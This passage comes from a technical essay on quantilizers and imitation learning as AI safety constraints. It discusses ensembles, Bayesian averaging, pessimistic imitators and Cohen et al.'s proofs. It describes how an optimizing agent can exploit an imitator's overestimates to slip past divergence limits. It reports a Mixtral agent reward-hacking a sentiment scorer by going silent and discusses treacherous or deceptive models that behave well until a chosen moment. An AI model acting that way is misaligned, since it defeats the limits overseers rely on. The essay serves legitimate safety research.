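Choi and colleagues measured how often a detector ranked a randomly chosen foreign image as stranger than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image, where guessing would give 50%. For house numbers, the figure was 7.5% with a single model and 100% with the ensemble score. For celebrity faces, it rose from 75.6% to 99.7%. The ensemble didn't help with upside-down CIFAR-10 images, where both methods stayed near 50%, and on fraudulent credit-card transactions it improved the figure only from 94.6% to 94.7%.

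Choi and colleagues were surprised by the successes, because in theory neither a high probability nor a good WAIC score shows that an image is typical of the data. They suspected that images of house numbers differed so much from the training images that the models' estimates depended heavily on chance variation in training. If so, the method may miss harmful actions that closely resemble ordinary ones. The evidence is also indirect, because a detector only has to rank images correctly, whereas a lower bound has to get the size of the probability right.

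*Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020), or DRIL, applied the idea to imitators. A policy that copies an expert tends to drift into situations that the expert never faced, where it makes more mistakes. Brantley and colleagues trained five imitators on bootstrap samples of the demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning to train another, penalizing it for actions on which the five disagreed. They measured disagreement by the variance of the probabilities that the five gave to the action. The penalty was +1 if this variance exceeded its 98th percentile on the demonstration data, and −1 otherwise.

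Trained on three demonstrations of the video game Breakout, DRIL scored 286.7 and plain copying scored 2.7. In Space Invaders, the scores were 555.7 and 257.0. But DRIL did about as well as plain copying on most of the six simulated movement tasks.

The results depended on how the method turned disagreement into a penalty. Using the raw variance cut the Breakout score to 70.9, possibly because an agent that receives only penalties can reduce them by ending the game early. *Continuous Mean-Zero Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning (CMZ-DRIL)* (Ford, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original two-valued penalty did worse than plain copying on two movement tasks, with rewards of 277 against 708 and 244 against 704. The paper's own version, a continuous penalty that averaged about zero, reached 1,690 and 1,140.

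DRIL is indirect evidence too. The experts were mostly trained agents instead of people, the penalty acted during training, and no separate utility score drew the imitator towards overestimated actions. Its measure, the variance of the members' probabilities, would also suit a quantilizer badly. If one of five members gives a rare action a probability of 0.02 and the other four give it 0.0001, the variance is about 0.00006. If three members give a common action 0.6 and two give it 0.4, the variance is about 0.0096. That is some 150 times as large, although the members' probabilities differ by a factor of only 1.5 instead of 200. A penalty for rare actions therefore needs to use logarithms or ratios of the probabilities.

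### Cheaper substitutes for large models

Training five large language models from scratch is too expensive for most developers. They can instead save several checkpoints from a single training run, an option listed in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024). However, *Deep Ensembles* (2019) found that models from one run give similar predictions even when their weights differ considerably, while training from different starting weights leads to quite different solutions.

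A more common approach uses LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the main model frozen. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) describes a typical setup of five adapters trained on one base model with different random seeds. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) instead learns a distribution over the weights of a single adapter, from which developers can draw several versions. Training took 1.23 times as long as it did for an ordinary adapter, while an ensemble took about three times as long.

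These savings reduce disagreement between the models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much of the spread remains when models share their early training. Their fitted formula for the share lost is 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445, where b/T is the shared fraction of training. Models that separate halfway through lose about 63% of the spread of fully independent models. LoRA pairs that branched off after 62.5% of training had a quarter to a half of the spread of models that branched at the same point and continued training all their weights. Together with the formula, this implies that the LoRA pairs kept roughly 8% to 15% of the spread of fully independent models.

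This spread behaves approximately like a variance, so the standard deviation would be about a third of its value for independent imitators. Tripling k could compensate if sharing reduced the disagreement about every action by the same factor, but nobody has shown that it does. The minimum has no such setting. Every adapter also starts with the base model's mistakes about human behaviour.

Many of these methods measure uncertainty in a form that a quantilizer can't use directly. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) takes the entropy of the adapters' average next-token prediction and subtracts the average of their separate entropies. The result describes the whole prediction, so a rare token hardly affects it. If the adapters disagree only about whether an action has probability 0.02 or 0.0001, as with the first candidate above, the measure is 0.006 nats. For the common action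 rated at 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.019 nats. Developers can instead take each adapter's probability for the candidate and apply one of the four rules to those numbers.

Disagreement among small models can also be used to estimate a large model's uncertainty. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, did this with small "draft" models trained on mathematics answers written by a model with 8 billion parameters. With 3-billion-parameter drafts, the estimates had an error of 0.204 when the drafts trained on separate parts of the data, and 0.317 when they all trained on the same data and differed only in random noise added to their starting weights. Both versions ranked cases about equally well, so separate data mainly made the size of the estimates more accurate, and a lower bound depends on that size. Running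 six drafts with 1 billion parameters each, plus one pass through the large model, took 58% as much computation as three passes through the large model.

Park and colleagues had no independent measure of the true uncertainty, so they simulated it by adding noise to the large model's weights. The method has a more basic problem for a quantilizer, because the drafts learn from the large model's output. If that model takes action X 10,000 times as often as people do, the drafts learn to do the same, and they may all give X similar probabilities.

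Single-pass methods don't need an ensemble. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) describes them as deriving an uncertainty score from one generation, either from the token probabilities or by asking the model to assess itself. Token probabilities alone can't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but other internal signals might. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano, 2026) studied models that send each token through a few of many specialized subnetworks, called experts. The researchers trained a classifier on measurements of how the model routed tokens among the experts and how much the experts' outputs agreed, along with more ordinary signals.

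The classifier's average score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, reached 0.91 for telling false answers from sound ones and 0.76 for individual tokens. Generation took about three times as long as usual. No single signal was reliable across both models tested. Agreement among experts, the closest analogue to agreement in an ensemble, scored 0.72 on one model and 0.40 on the other.

The training labels came from another language model, which compared answers with reference documents. An equivalent for imitators would need examples of actions to which the imitator assigns substantial probability but which people would hardly ever take, and no reference document exists for those. Even with such examples, the classifier would produce only a suspicion score. Developers could reject candidates whose scores exceed a threshold, but to use the scores for thinning, they would first have to work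 out how large an overestimation ratio each score implies.

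## Bayesian averaging and why it can leave the overestimate in place

The ensemble rules treat every member alike. A Bayesian method instead gives more weight to models that predicted the demonstrations well. It starts with a prior, which gives each candidate model of human behaviour a weight before any data arrive. It then multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to the demonstrations, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. These new weights are the posterior. The posterior mixture M averages the models' predictions using them:

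M(a) = w₁p₁(a) + w₂p₂(a) + …

Here pᵢ(a) is the probability that model i gives to action a, and wᵢ is the model's posterior weight. The plain mean of an ensemble is the special case with equal weights.

Suppose there are only two models of how often people take X, the harmful action in the five-action example. Under the first they take it once in a million choices, and under the second once in ten. The prior gives each model a weight of 50%. Now suppose there are 21 demonstrations of the same situation, none of them X. Under the second model, the probability of such a record is 0.9²¹, or about 11%, so that model's weight falls to 9.9%. M(X) is then about 0.0099, almost the same as the imitator's 0.01 in the original example. After 100 such demonstrations it is 0.0000037, and most of the overestimate has gone.

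How fast M(X) falls depends on the prior. If the prior treats every rate between zero and one as equally likely, M(X) is 1/(n + 2) after n demonstrations without X. That is 1% after 98 demonstrations and one in a million after about a million.

### The case for averaging

The main argument for averaging comes from decision analysis. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate tends to be too high, because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen. The decision-maker should therefore expect to be disappointed, and the expected disappointment is largest when the options are about equally good. This pattern remained when Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*,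 replaced simulated sizes of the disappointment that a programming error had distorted.

Their remedy is to set a prior over the true values, calculate each option's posterior mean, and choose the option with the highest. Suppose the true values of three options vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates have errors of the same size. The highest estimate averages 1.20, but the true value of that option averages only 0.60. The posterior mean here is half the estimate, so it also averages 0.60 for the chosen option, and the expected disappointment is zero. Halving every estimate doesn't change the ranking, so the decision-maker picks the same option as before but no longer overestimates it on average.

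This works because the posterior is already conditioned on all the data that determined the choice. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) gives the algebra. Restricting attention to the selected cases divides the joint probability of the data and true value by the chance of selection, and divides the probability of the data by the same number. The posterior is the ratio of these two probabilities, so it doesn't change. The derivation assumes that the true values follow the prior.

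A simulation shows how much depends on that assumption. In *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, Yekutieli (2008) generated 100,000 true values, most of them close to zero, and a noisy measurement of each. He selected the 932 whose measurements stood out most and computed a 95% interval for each. With the correct prior, 95.3% of these intervals contained the true value. With a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible, only 65.4% did, even though the flat-prior intervals for all 100,000 values contained the true value 95.1% of the time. An imitator's probabilities can likewise be accurate on average but wrong for the actions that selection favours.

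### Applying the result to human probabilities

Smith and Winkler corrected estimates of value, whereas a quantilizer needs estimates of human probabilities. The argument carries over, up to a point. M(a) is the posterior mean of H(a), so the usual bound for a quantilizer, with M as its base, becomes

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × posterior expected human cost.

The last term is the average cost people would incur if each model were true with its posterior probability. The bound holds for whatever actions the utility function favours, so it needs no further adjustment for selection.

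In the two-model example, however, the bound guarantees very little. After the 21 demonstrations, X contributes about 9.9 to the posterior expected human cost, because M(X) is 0.0099 and X costs 1,000. With q = 0.02, the bound allows 50 times as much, or about 493. The quantilizer reaches this limit, since it picks X about 49% of the time. If the first model is true, the expected cost of people choosing X is 0.001, and a quantilizer over H would have kept that cost to at most 0.05.

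This is consistent with Smith and Winkler. Suppose the prior is right, and consider many cases with the same record of 21 demonstrations. In 9.9% of them, people take X a tenth of the time, so the average human probability across all the cases equals M(X). In the remaining 90%, M(X) overestimates the human probability by a factor of about 9,900. With the posterior mean, the *differences* between estimated and true probabilities average zero, but a quantilizer's safety depends on their *ratio*, which can still be very large in most cases. The developers also face only one H. Yekutieli shows that Bayesian estimates need adjusting for selection when the unknown quantity is a fixed constant and not a fresh draw from the prior.

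A better prior would reduce the posterior expected cost. People usually avoid disasters, so a prior could give little weight to models in which they often take disastrous actions. But the designers would have to identify those actions in advance, and they use a quantilizer because they can't list every harm.

Another weakness of a mixture as a safeguard is that one model with a high probability for a can keep M(a) from falling very low. M(a) is at least wᵢpᵢ(a) for every model i, however low the other models put a. For M(X) to fall to one in a million, a model that puts X at 0.1 must have a weight below one in 100,000. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares averaging to a committee voting on whether an action is dangerous, when one unknown member has the correct theory. The vote goes wrong if that member is in the minority.

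They also tested averaging in a simulated game. This is indirect evidence, because the models predicted harm and not human behaviour. An agent chose repeatedly among ten actions with unknown rewards, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. One safeguard blocked each action whose posterior average probability of an explosion exceeded a limit. There were no explosions with a strict limit, but there were many with looser limits, and the agent then generally earned less than one whose safeguard used the true probabilities. These conditions favoured averaging, because the prior was correct and there were only 1,024 possible reward vectors.

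### Why small divergences don't add up

Cohen and colleagues made a more general case against Bayesian imitators as safety constraints. It uses KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution A is from another, B:

KL(A‖B) = sum over actions of A(a) × ln[A(a)/B(a)].

This is the average evidence, in nats, that an observer would get for A over B by watching actions drawn from A. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and infinite when some action is possible under A but impossible under B.

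Ordinary distances satisfy the triangle inequality: the direct distance between two points is never greater than the distance by way of a third. If KL divergence did too, an agent close to the imitator would also be close to the humans whenever the imitator was. The five-action example shows otherwise. These are the figures for a quantilizer over P with q = 0.02:

| Divergence | Nats |
|---|---|
| Humans from the imitator, KL(H‖P) | 0.01 |
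| Quantilizer from the imitator, KL(Q‖P) | 3.57 |
| Quantilizer from the humans, KL(Q‖H) | 8.17 |

The first two add up to 3.58, less than half of the third. If people never took X, the third would be infinite and the other two would hardly change.

A Bayesian imitator is reliable only in the first of these directions. If the true model has posterior weight w, then M(a) is at least w × H(a) for every action, so the mixture can't underestimate any action by more than a factor of 1/w, and KL(H‖M) is at most ln(1/w). No matching limit applies to overestimates, which are the errors that selection exploits.

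Measuring distance by total variation instead would not solve this. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose an optimizer starts from the true human distribution H and may move a tenth of the probability. It will put the whole tenth on X, which has the highest score, raising its probability from one in a million to 10%. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that under such a limit, only actions that are optimal for the utility function gain probability, even when the imitator is perfect. KL divergence is stricter because it penalizes large ratios between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to an action.

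### Theorem 1: every model has a twin

The main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian imitator that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Its candidate models are all the computer programs that can predict a sequence. A program of n bits gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler models start with more weight. The Kolmogorov complexity K of something is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

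People choose the first actions in the sequence and an agent chooses the later ones. The agent has a utility function U, and its total KL divergence from the mixture M must stay within a limit. The theorem matters when a nearly maximal score would be dangerous, for instance because the best way to get it is to take control of the reward signal.

Now let E be some event that has never happened before and happens now. For any target short of the highest achievable score, Theorem 1 states that some policy beats the target after E while staying close to M. The proof goes as follows:

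1. Take any model of human behaviour and write a twin for it. The twin makes the same predictions as the original until E happens. From then on, it predicts that the demonstrators will follow a policy that beats the target.
2. The twin's program is longer than the original by some number of bits, Δ. The extra code has to recognize E, compute U, and search for the policy. The search also needs a number derived from the target so that it knows when to stop. The twin's prior weight is therefore about 2⁻ᐃ times that of the original.
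3. E has never happened, so the twin and the original have made identical predictions about everything so far. The demonstrations can't change the ratio of their weights.
4. This is true for every model, so the twins together hold at least about 2⁻ᐃ of the posterior weight when E happens.
5. M therefore gives every course of action at least 2⁻ᐃ times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The policy's total divergence from M is at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

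Δ does not depend on the human data or the length of the agent's life. The agent uses some of its allowance to make the switch and almost none to continue afterwards. It can also wait for a suitable event by imitating people, which uses none of the allowance. A limit can prevent this only if it is smaller than the amount needed for the switch.

The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes what such a policy might look like in a language model. Hard selection could make the model imitate a deceptive AI posing as a capable and well-meaning biologist. The text so far is equally consistent with that AI and with a real biologist, so it doesn't rule out the AI.

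How worrying this is for a particular system depends on Δ, which the theorem does not specify. The extra code includes a search procedure, which may well take hundreds of bits, and its length depends on the programming language. A limit of 20 nats is about 29 bits, so if Δ were 300 bits, the theorem would leave open whether an agent with that limit could behave this way.

For a quantilizer, a single selection poses much less risk than the theorem suggests. If Δ were 30 and the twins were the only source of the harmful policy, M would give that policy a probability of about one in a billion. One selection among complete policies at q = 0.02 could multiply this by 50, to about one in 20 million. But a system that quantilizes at each step can multiply it by 50 each time, and after six selections the permitted factor exceeds 2³⁰. The imitator makes this worse because it treats the system's own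 past actions as if the demonstrators had taken them. Each action typical of the twins raises their weight, so the imitator gives the next such action a higher probability of being what a human would do.

### Why more demonstrations barely help

More data usually improves a Bayesian model. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior converges on the true model when observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the candidate models are distinct and can be listed, and the true model has some prior weight. The two-model example behaves this way because each new demonstration without X counts against the second model.

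Demonstrations don't count against a twin, because it differs from its original only after an event that none of them contains. Extra data can help only by including more of the simple events, which can no longer trigger a switch once they have happened. The remaining twins depend on more complicated events, so they need longer programs.

Cohen and colleagues show in their Proposition 2 that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. The proof uses the event "step T has arrived". Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so however long the record is, some event of this kind is easy to describe and has not happened yet. After a billion steps, for example, step 10¹² still lies ahead, and after a trillion steps, so does step 10¹⁰⁰.

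The simplest such event may be very far in the future, so the proposition doesn't show that one will occur during a system's working life. Cohen and colleagues argue that the proposition is relevant in practice by pointing to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. The analogy is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often a new event is also simple enough to matter.

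### The silent teacher

The experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, in which the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing, tested whether anything like this happens in practice. Mixtral served as the agent's base and also wrote the student's replies. A separate sentiment model, DistilBERT, scored each reply from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for an empty one. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and empty turns use very few of them, so the agent can collect many rewards of 0.5 from a silent conversation in the space of a few longer replies. The agents with the larger allowance switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns.

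Developers usually subtract a fixed penalty for divergence at each token. Cohen and colleagues tried this first, but the agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a rewarding strategy or never learned anything. They then built a network that could not exceed a total budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence per conversation. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others, so the 10-nat results describe agents that optimized successfully.

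The agents spent a large part of their budget on the first few replies, which established the silence. With 20 nats they could keep it up. With 10 nats they managed it only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base, 84.7% | Base, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base, 88.7% | Base, 96.0% |
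| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

With larger budgets, the teacher became worse and simpler. Starting the behaviour used up budget once, and repeating it then used little more, as one would expect from the proof of Theorem 1.

The cause may nevertheless be different, because Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian imitator. Cohen and colleagues point out that its training objective, minimizing log loss, is the right one from a Bayesian point of view, but that doesn't make its predictions a posterior mixture. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested how language models update on examples in their input. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's current prediction must equal the average of the later predictions it expects to make. The language models violated this condition,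 and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. The silent teacher may therefore result from a tendency to continue any repeated pattern rather than from Bayesian uncertainty about what people would do. A selector could exploit either one, but a better Bayesian approximation would correct only the tendency to continue patterns.

Cohen and colleagues say that their experiment also did not verify the theory's claim that high-scoring policies are simple because a short program can search for them, since silence is simple for an unrelated reason.

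The agents were also reinforcement learners with a limit on *average* divergence, which is looser than a quantilizer's cap on each action. A limit of 10 nats would let an agent do something in half its conversations that the base model does in about one in two billion. A quantilizer with q = 1/22,026, whose divergence can never exceed 10 nats, would do the same thing in at most about one in 88,000 conversations. The experiment is good evidence that strong optimization can exploit a language model's overestimates, but it doesn't measure how often a quantilizer would do so.

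### Replies since publication

Cohen and colleagues published the paper in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence without changing its central claim about Bayesian imitators. Nobody seems to have replicated the Mixtral experiment since, and most of the direct replies are informal.

In a LessWrong discussion of the work by Cohen and colleagues, the main objection was to the remedy, which replaces the average with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives. One commenter wrote that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. One reply was that anyone who can extend past judgements of reward to a new situation can probably extend past patterns of normal behaviour too. The response was that judgements of reward extend further than patterns of behaviour. People would recognize a cure for malaria as good, even if it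 involved steps they would never have taken themselves. The original objection also applies to quantilizers, since any limit based on human probabilities gives up some unusual good actions.

One commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which fool a classifier with changes too small for a person to notice. Combining several resolutions of an image helps against those, so the commenter suggested checking text at several levels, from single tokens to a summary of the whole. Once the teacher has gone silent, each further silence is likely, but "the teacher ignored the student throughout" would be an odd summary of a lesson. The commenter added that someone would need to test whether a model gives such summaries a low probability.

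## Taking the minimum over plausible models and asking for help

The posterior mixture overestimates X because one model that gives X a high probability can keep the average high. If the imitator instead uses the *lowest* probability among its plausible models, one model with a low probability is enough to bring the estimate down. The pessimistic imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) underestimates the probability of each action in this way, and asks a human for help with the probability left over. An ensemble can also take a minimum, but for this imitator a theorem limits the chance that the lower bounds are ever too high.

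### How the imitator chooses

Each time it has to act, the imitator goes through four steps:

1. It ranks its models of the human by posterior weight, so that w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ and so on.
2. It keeps model n if wₙ ≥ α × (w₁ + … + wₙ), where α is a small number that the designers choose.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it. This is the lower bound, L(a).
4. It takes action a with probability L(a). With the remaining probability, 1 − Z, it asks the human to choose.

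Suppose five models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005, and α is 0.05. The third model passes because 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98. The fourth fails because 0.015 is less than 0.05 × 0.995, and the fifth also fails. The sum in the rule never exceeds one, so every model with a weight of at least α passes. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious.

Only the human's choices change the weights. The imitator's own past actions don't count as evidence of what people do, so it can't pick up a bad habit from them, as an ordinary language model can from its own output.

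In the previous section's two-model example, the first model gives X a probability of one in a million and the second gives it one in ten. After 21 demonstrations, the second model still had a weight of 9.9%, so with α = 0.01 the pessimistic imitator keeps both models and uses the lower probability for X. If the second model gives every other action 90% of the probability that the first does, Z is 0.9 and the imitator asks for help about 10% of the time. After 44 demonstrations without X, the second model's weight drops below 1%, and the imitator discards it and stops asking for help.

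If the second model had been correct, the imitator would have underestimated the probability of X for a while. It would have asked for help more often as a result, but X would not have become more likely than it is among humans.

### Three fussy clients

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the method with a travel agent who has three demanding clients. When a client needs a restaurant, the agent sends the team that finds one four yes-or-no answers about whether it should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. She varies her answers from night to night and couldn't write down the probabilities, but for each client and each question, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With three possible values for each of the 12 probabilities, there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible models, one of which is true.

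A client quits when some other set of probabilities fits the record of recommendations more than 100 times as well as the right set does. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star quits after a single restaurant without one.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator ran for 32,768 steps, and a client needed a restaurant on about three in eight of them. Over 20 random seeds, it asked the agent for help an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, and no client ever quit. It asked on 1.5% of all steps, or about 4% of the steps with a request.

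One run detailed in the paper illustrates how cautious the rule is. At step 1,000, a single model held nearly all the posterior weight for the second client and gave the answers "no, yes, no, yes" a probability of 0.22. Another model, with a weight of about one in four million, gave them 0.11, so the imitator used 0.11. The published weights imply that the agent had already answered for this client 44 times, and that the imitator would still ask her about 63% of the time when the client needed a restaurant. A posterior mixture would have matched the leading model almost exactly and never asked her.

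The total of 487 questions follows from the choice of α. To discard a model, the imitator needs evidence of about 10¹⁴ to 1 against it, or 46.5 bits. An answer that helps distinguish a probability of 2/3 from one of 1/3 gives a third of a bit on average, so the imitator needs about 140 answers per client, or 420 for three clients. The total is a little higher because the imitator has to wait for the slowest of each client's four questions. Making α ten times smaller would add only about 30 questions.

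The example suits the method because the true model is in the class and the alternatives differ from it by large steps. A real demonstrator could differ much less from the nearest wrong model, and telling the two apart would then take many more answers.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the true model. The probability that this model passes the test at every step, forever, is at least

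1 − α/w.

This kind of result holds because the inverse of the true model's posterior weight never rises on average, as Cohen (posting as michaelcohen, 2021) mentions in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, his Alignment Forum announcement of the paper. The inverse starts at 1/w. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has a chance of at most 1/c of ever reaching c times its starting value. The true model fails the test only if the inverse grows beyond 1/α, which is w/α times its starting value, so the chance of failure is at most α/w. In the restaurant example, if all the models start with equal weights, that is about five in a billion.

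As long as the true model is among those kept, the minimum can't exceed its prediction, so L(a) ≤ H(a) for every action at every step. The ensemble bounds needed a stricter penalty as the number of candidates grew, because each bound could fail separately. Here, all the bounds hold if the true model passes the test, however many candidates the selector examines.

These bounds would be useless if the imitator asked all the time. Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step, and let |A| be the number of possible actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

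expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

Since the sum of the cubes of θ is finite, θ must tend to zero, but the total number of questions can still be infinite. If θ were 1/√t at step t, for example, the sum would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and would never stop asking. They also prove that the imitator's probabilities converge to the human's as long as the true model remains among those kept.

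Another theorem is about events that unfold over many steps, such as a client quitting. At a single step, the chance of action a is L(a) if the imitator acts, plus θH(a) if it hands over to the human. The total is at most (1 + θ)H(a). Over a long history these factors multiply, so even valid bounds allow an unlikely event to become more likely if the imitator asks often. The theorem shows that, over a fixed number of steps, an event's probability under the imitator tends to zero as its probability under the human does. For a very unlikely event, the limit is roughly

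t² × s / (ln 1/p)³,

where t is the number of steps, p is the probability under the human, and s is the right-hand side of the bound on θ³. It applies to the event happening while the true model remains among those kept.

Earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts, as when a driving agent gets a new car after every crash, and usually that no single loss exceeds a known limit. This theorem needs neither assumption, but it does require that people and the environment respond the same way whether the imitator or the human chose an action. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that the imitator choosing an action and the human choosing it are physically different events, and that an attack might exploit the difference.

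### From the imitator to a quantilizer

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda wrote about imitation and did not consider a selector with a utility score, but their result can be extended to one with a short argument. A quantilizer that fills its pool using valid lower bounds keeps the original guarantee, Q(a) ≤ H(a)/q, whenever Z is at least q. If it uses the pessimistic imitator's bounds, then with probability at least 1 − α/w the guarantee holds at every step where Z is at least q. The argument for 1 − α/w doesn't depend on how the system picks its own actions, because only human choices change the weights.

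In the two-model example with q = 0.02, suppose the first model is true and gives A, B, C and D the same probabilities as H in the original example. After the 21 demonstrations, L is one in a million for X, 0.018 for D and 0.072 for C. The quantilizer over L picks X 0.005% of the time, compared with about 49% for the quantilizer over the mixture. It picks D 90% of the time and C the remaining 10%. Its average true value is 9.75, compared with 9.95 for the quantilizer over H itself.

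Filling the pool in this way needs no questions as long as Z is at least q, but without questions the imitator learns nothing new and L stays low. The system can instead ask with probability 1 − Z and quantilize otherwise. The chance of action a is then at most

Z × H(a)/q + (1 − Z) × H(a),

which is no more than H(a)/q, so the guarantee survives. The paper proves that questions become rare only for the imitator acting alone. A quantilizer may seek out unfamiliar situations in which the models disagree, so a developer can't take for granted that it will ask as seldom.

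The twins from the previous section, which predict harmful behaviour only after some new event, are much less dangerous when the imitator takes the minimum over models. As long as the true model is among them, a twin can't raise the probability of any action above what the true model assigns. It can only lower the probability of what people would really do. The imitator then asks a human for help, and the answer is evidence against the twin.

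*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, the 2024 paper on Bayesian imitators, proves the matching result for reinforcement learners with a limit on KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues choose a failure probability δ and set α below δw, so that the true model stays among those kept with probability at least 1 − δ. If it does, any policy within a given KL limit of L is also within that limit of the humans' policy H. This is because KL divergence averages ln[π(a)/L(a)], where π is the learner's policy, and replacing L(a) with H(a), which is at least as large, cannot increase the average.

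The quantilizer above has a divergence of 3.55 nats from L and 3.45 from H, compared with 8.17 from H for the quantilizer over P.

If people never take an action, the pessimistic imitator also gives it a probability of zero, so no policy within the limit can take it. If L is zero for every action, no policy is within the limit and the learner has to decline to act. Cohen and colleagues note that scoring an unfinished sequence as zero would encourage the learner to act whenever the limit permits.

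They sum up the change as replacing the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They also say their imitator is the only one yet shown to stay at or below the human's probabilities with high probability.

### What the guarantees require

The first requirement is that the true model be among the candidates. In theory the class can be very broad, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest all programs that run in linear time, with shorter programs getting more prior weight. The imitator can also be larger than the human it models, so it doesn't have to contain a model of the whole world, including itself. But they concede that a computational model will never match a real demonstrator exactly. They suggest that if the best available approximation seldom causes some bad event, the imitator may seldom cause it either, but they haven't proved this. *When Does Online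 Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that theoretical results for models that learn from their own outputs typically rely on the assumption that the true model is among the candidates, or on simplified classes of policies.

At any one moment, a quantilizer can rely on a weaker assumption. The bound for X is valid if at least one kept model doesn't overestimate X, even if that model is wrong about everything else. But the imitator may later discard that model. Suppose a model is right about X but predicts ordinary actions slightly worse than a rival that overestimates X, losing 0.01 nats per demonstration relative to it. If the two start with equal weights and α is 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator discards the model that is right about X after about 3,200 demonstrations. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the true model. More data can therefore make the bound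 for X worse if the class doesn't include the true model.

The second requirement is a good choice of α, which should be a few orders of magnitude below w. But the designers don't know w, since they don't know which model is true. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say they can't offer general guidance. If α is above w, the guarantee 1 − α/w is negative and rules nothing out. Setting α too low is safer than setting it too high, and would have done little harm in the restaurant example. In a richer model class, though, a very low α keeps many strange models, and each can cause more questions.

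The guaranteed limits also get worse very quickly as w shrinks. Since α has to be below w, the limit on θ³ grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. In the restaurant example it is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, even though the sum can't exceed the number of steps, 32,768. The limit on unlikely events is uninformative in that example unless the event's probability under the human is below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). No practical system could rely on these limits. The example's good results come from the evidence in the agent's answers, not from the proven rates.

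Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could remove it. They suggest collecting a batch of demonstrations first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If half the weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, one demonstration nearly doubles the weight on the true model. But if the wrong models each err at a different step, each demonstration removes only one of them, and the weight on the true model hardly increases.

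### How many questions it takes

The discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* centred on this second case. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described a human who always acts predictably, N models of that human, only one of which is right, and N decisions. On one unknown decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong model predicts a different action from the right one, and the rest predict correctly. Since one model differs from all the others on every decision, the imitator can't tell the decisions apart and has to ask for help every time. With equal prior weights w, it asks N = 1/w questions.

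Christiano guessed that the correct model of a human has a prior weight w below 2^(−10¹⁴), which would make asking 1/w questions impossible. Cohen agreed that no method could do better in this case and said his own proven bound was worse. But he thought the case was unrealistic because a real observation, such as a paragraph of text, would rule out at least half of the wrong models that start with more weight than the correct one. The number of questions would then grow only with the logarithm of 1/w.

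He accepted that this phase might end. The remaining models would be those the thread calls treacherous, which predict people correctly until a chosen moment and then deliberately make a false prediction to bring about some outcome. From then on, the important quantity is the prior weight of the treacherous models relative to that of the true model.

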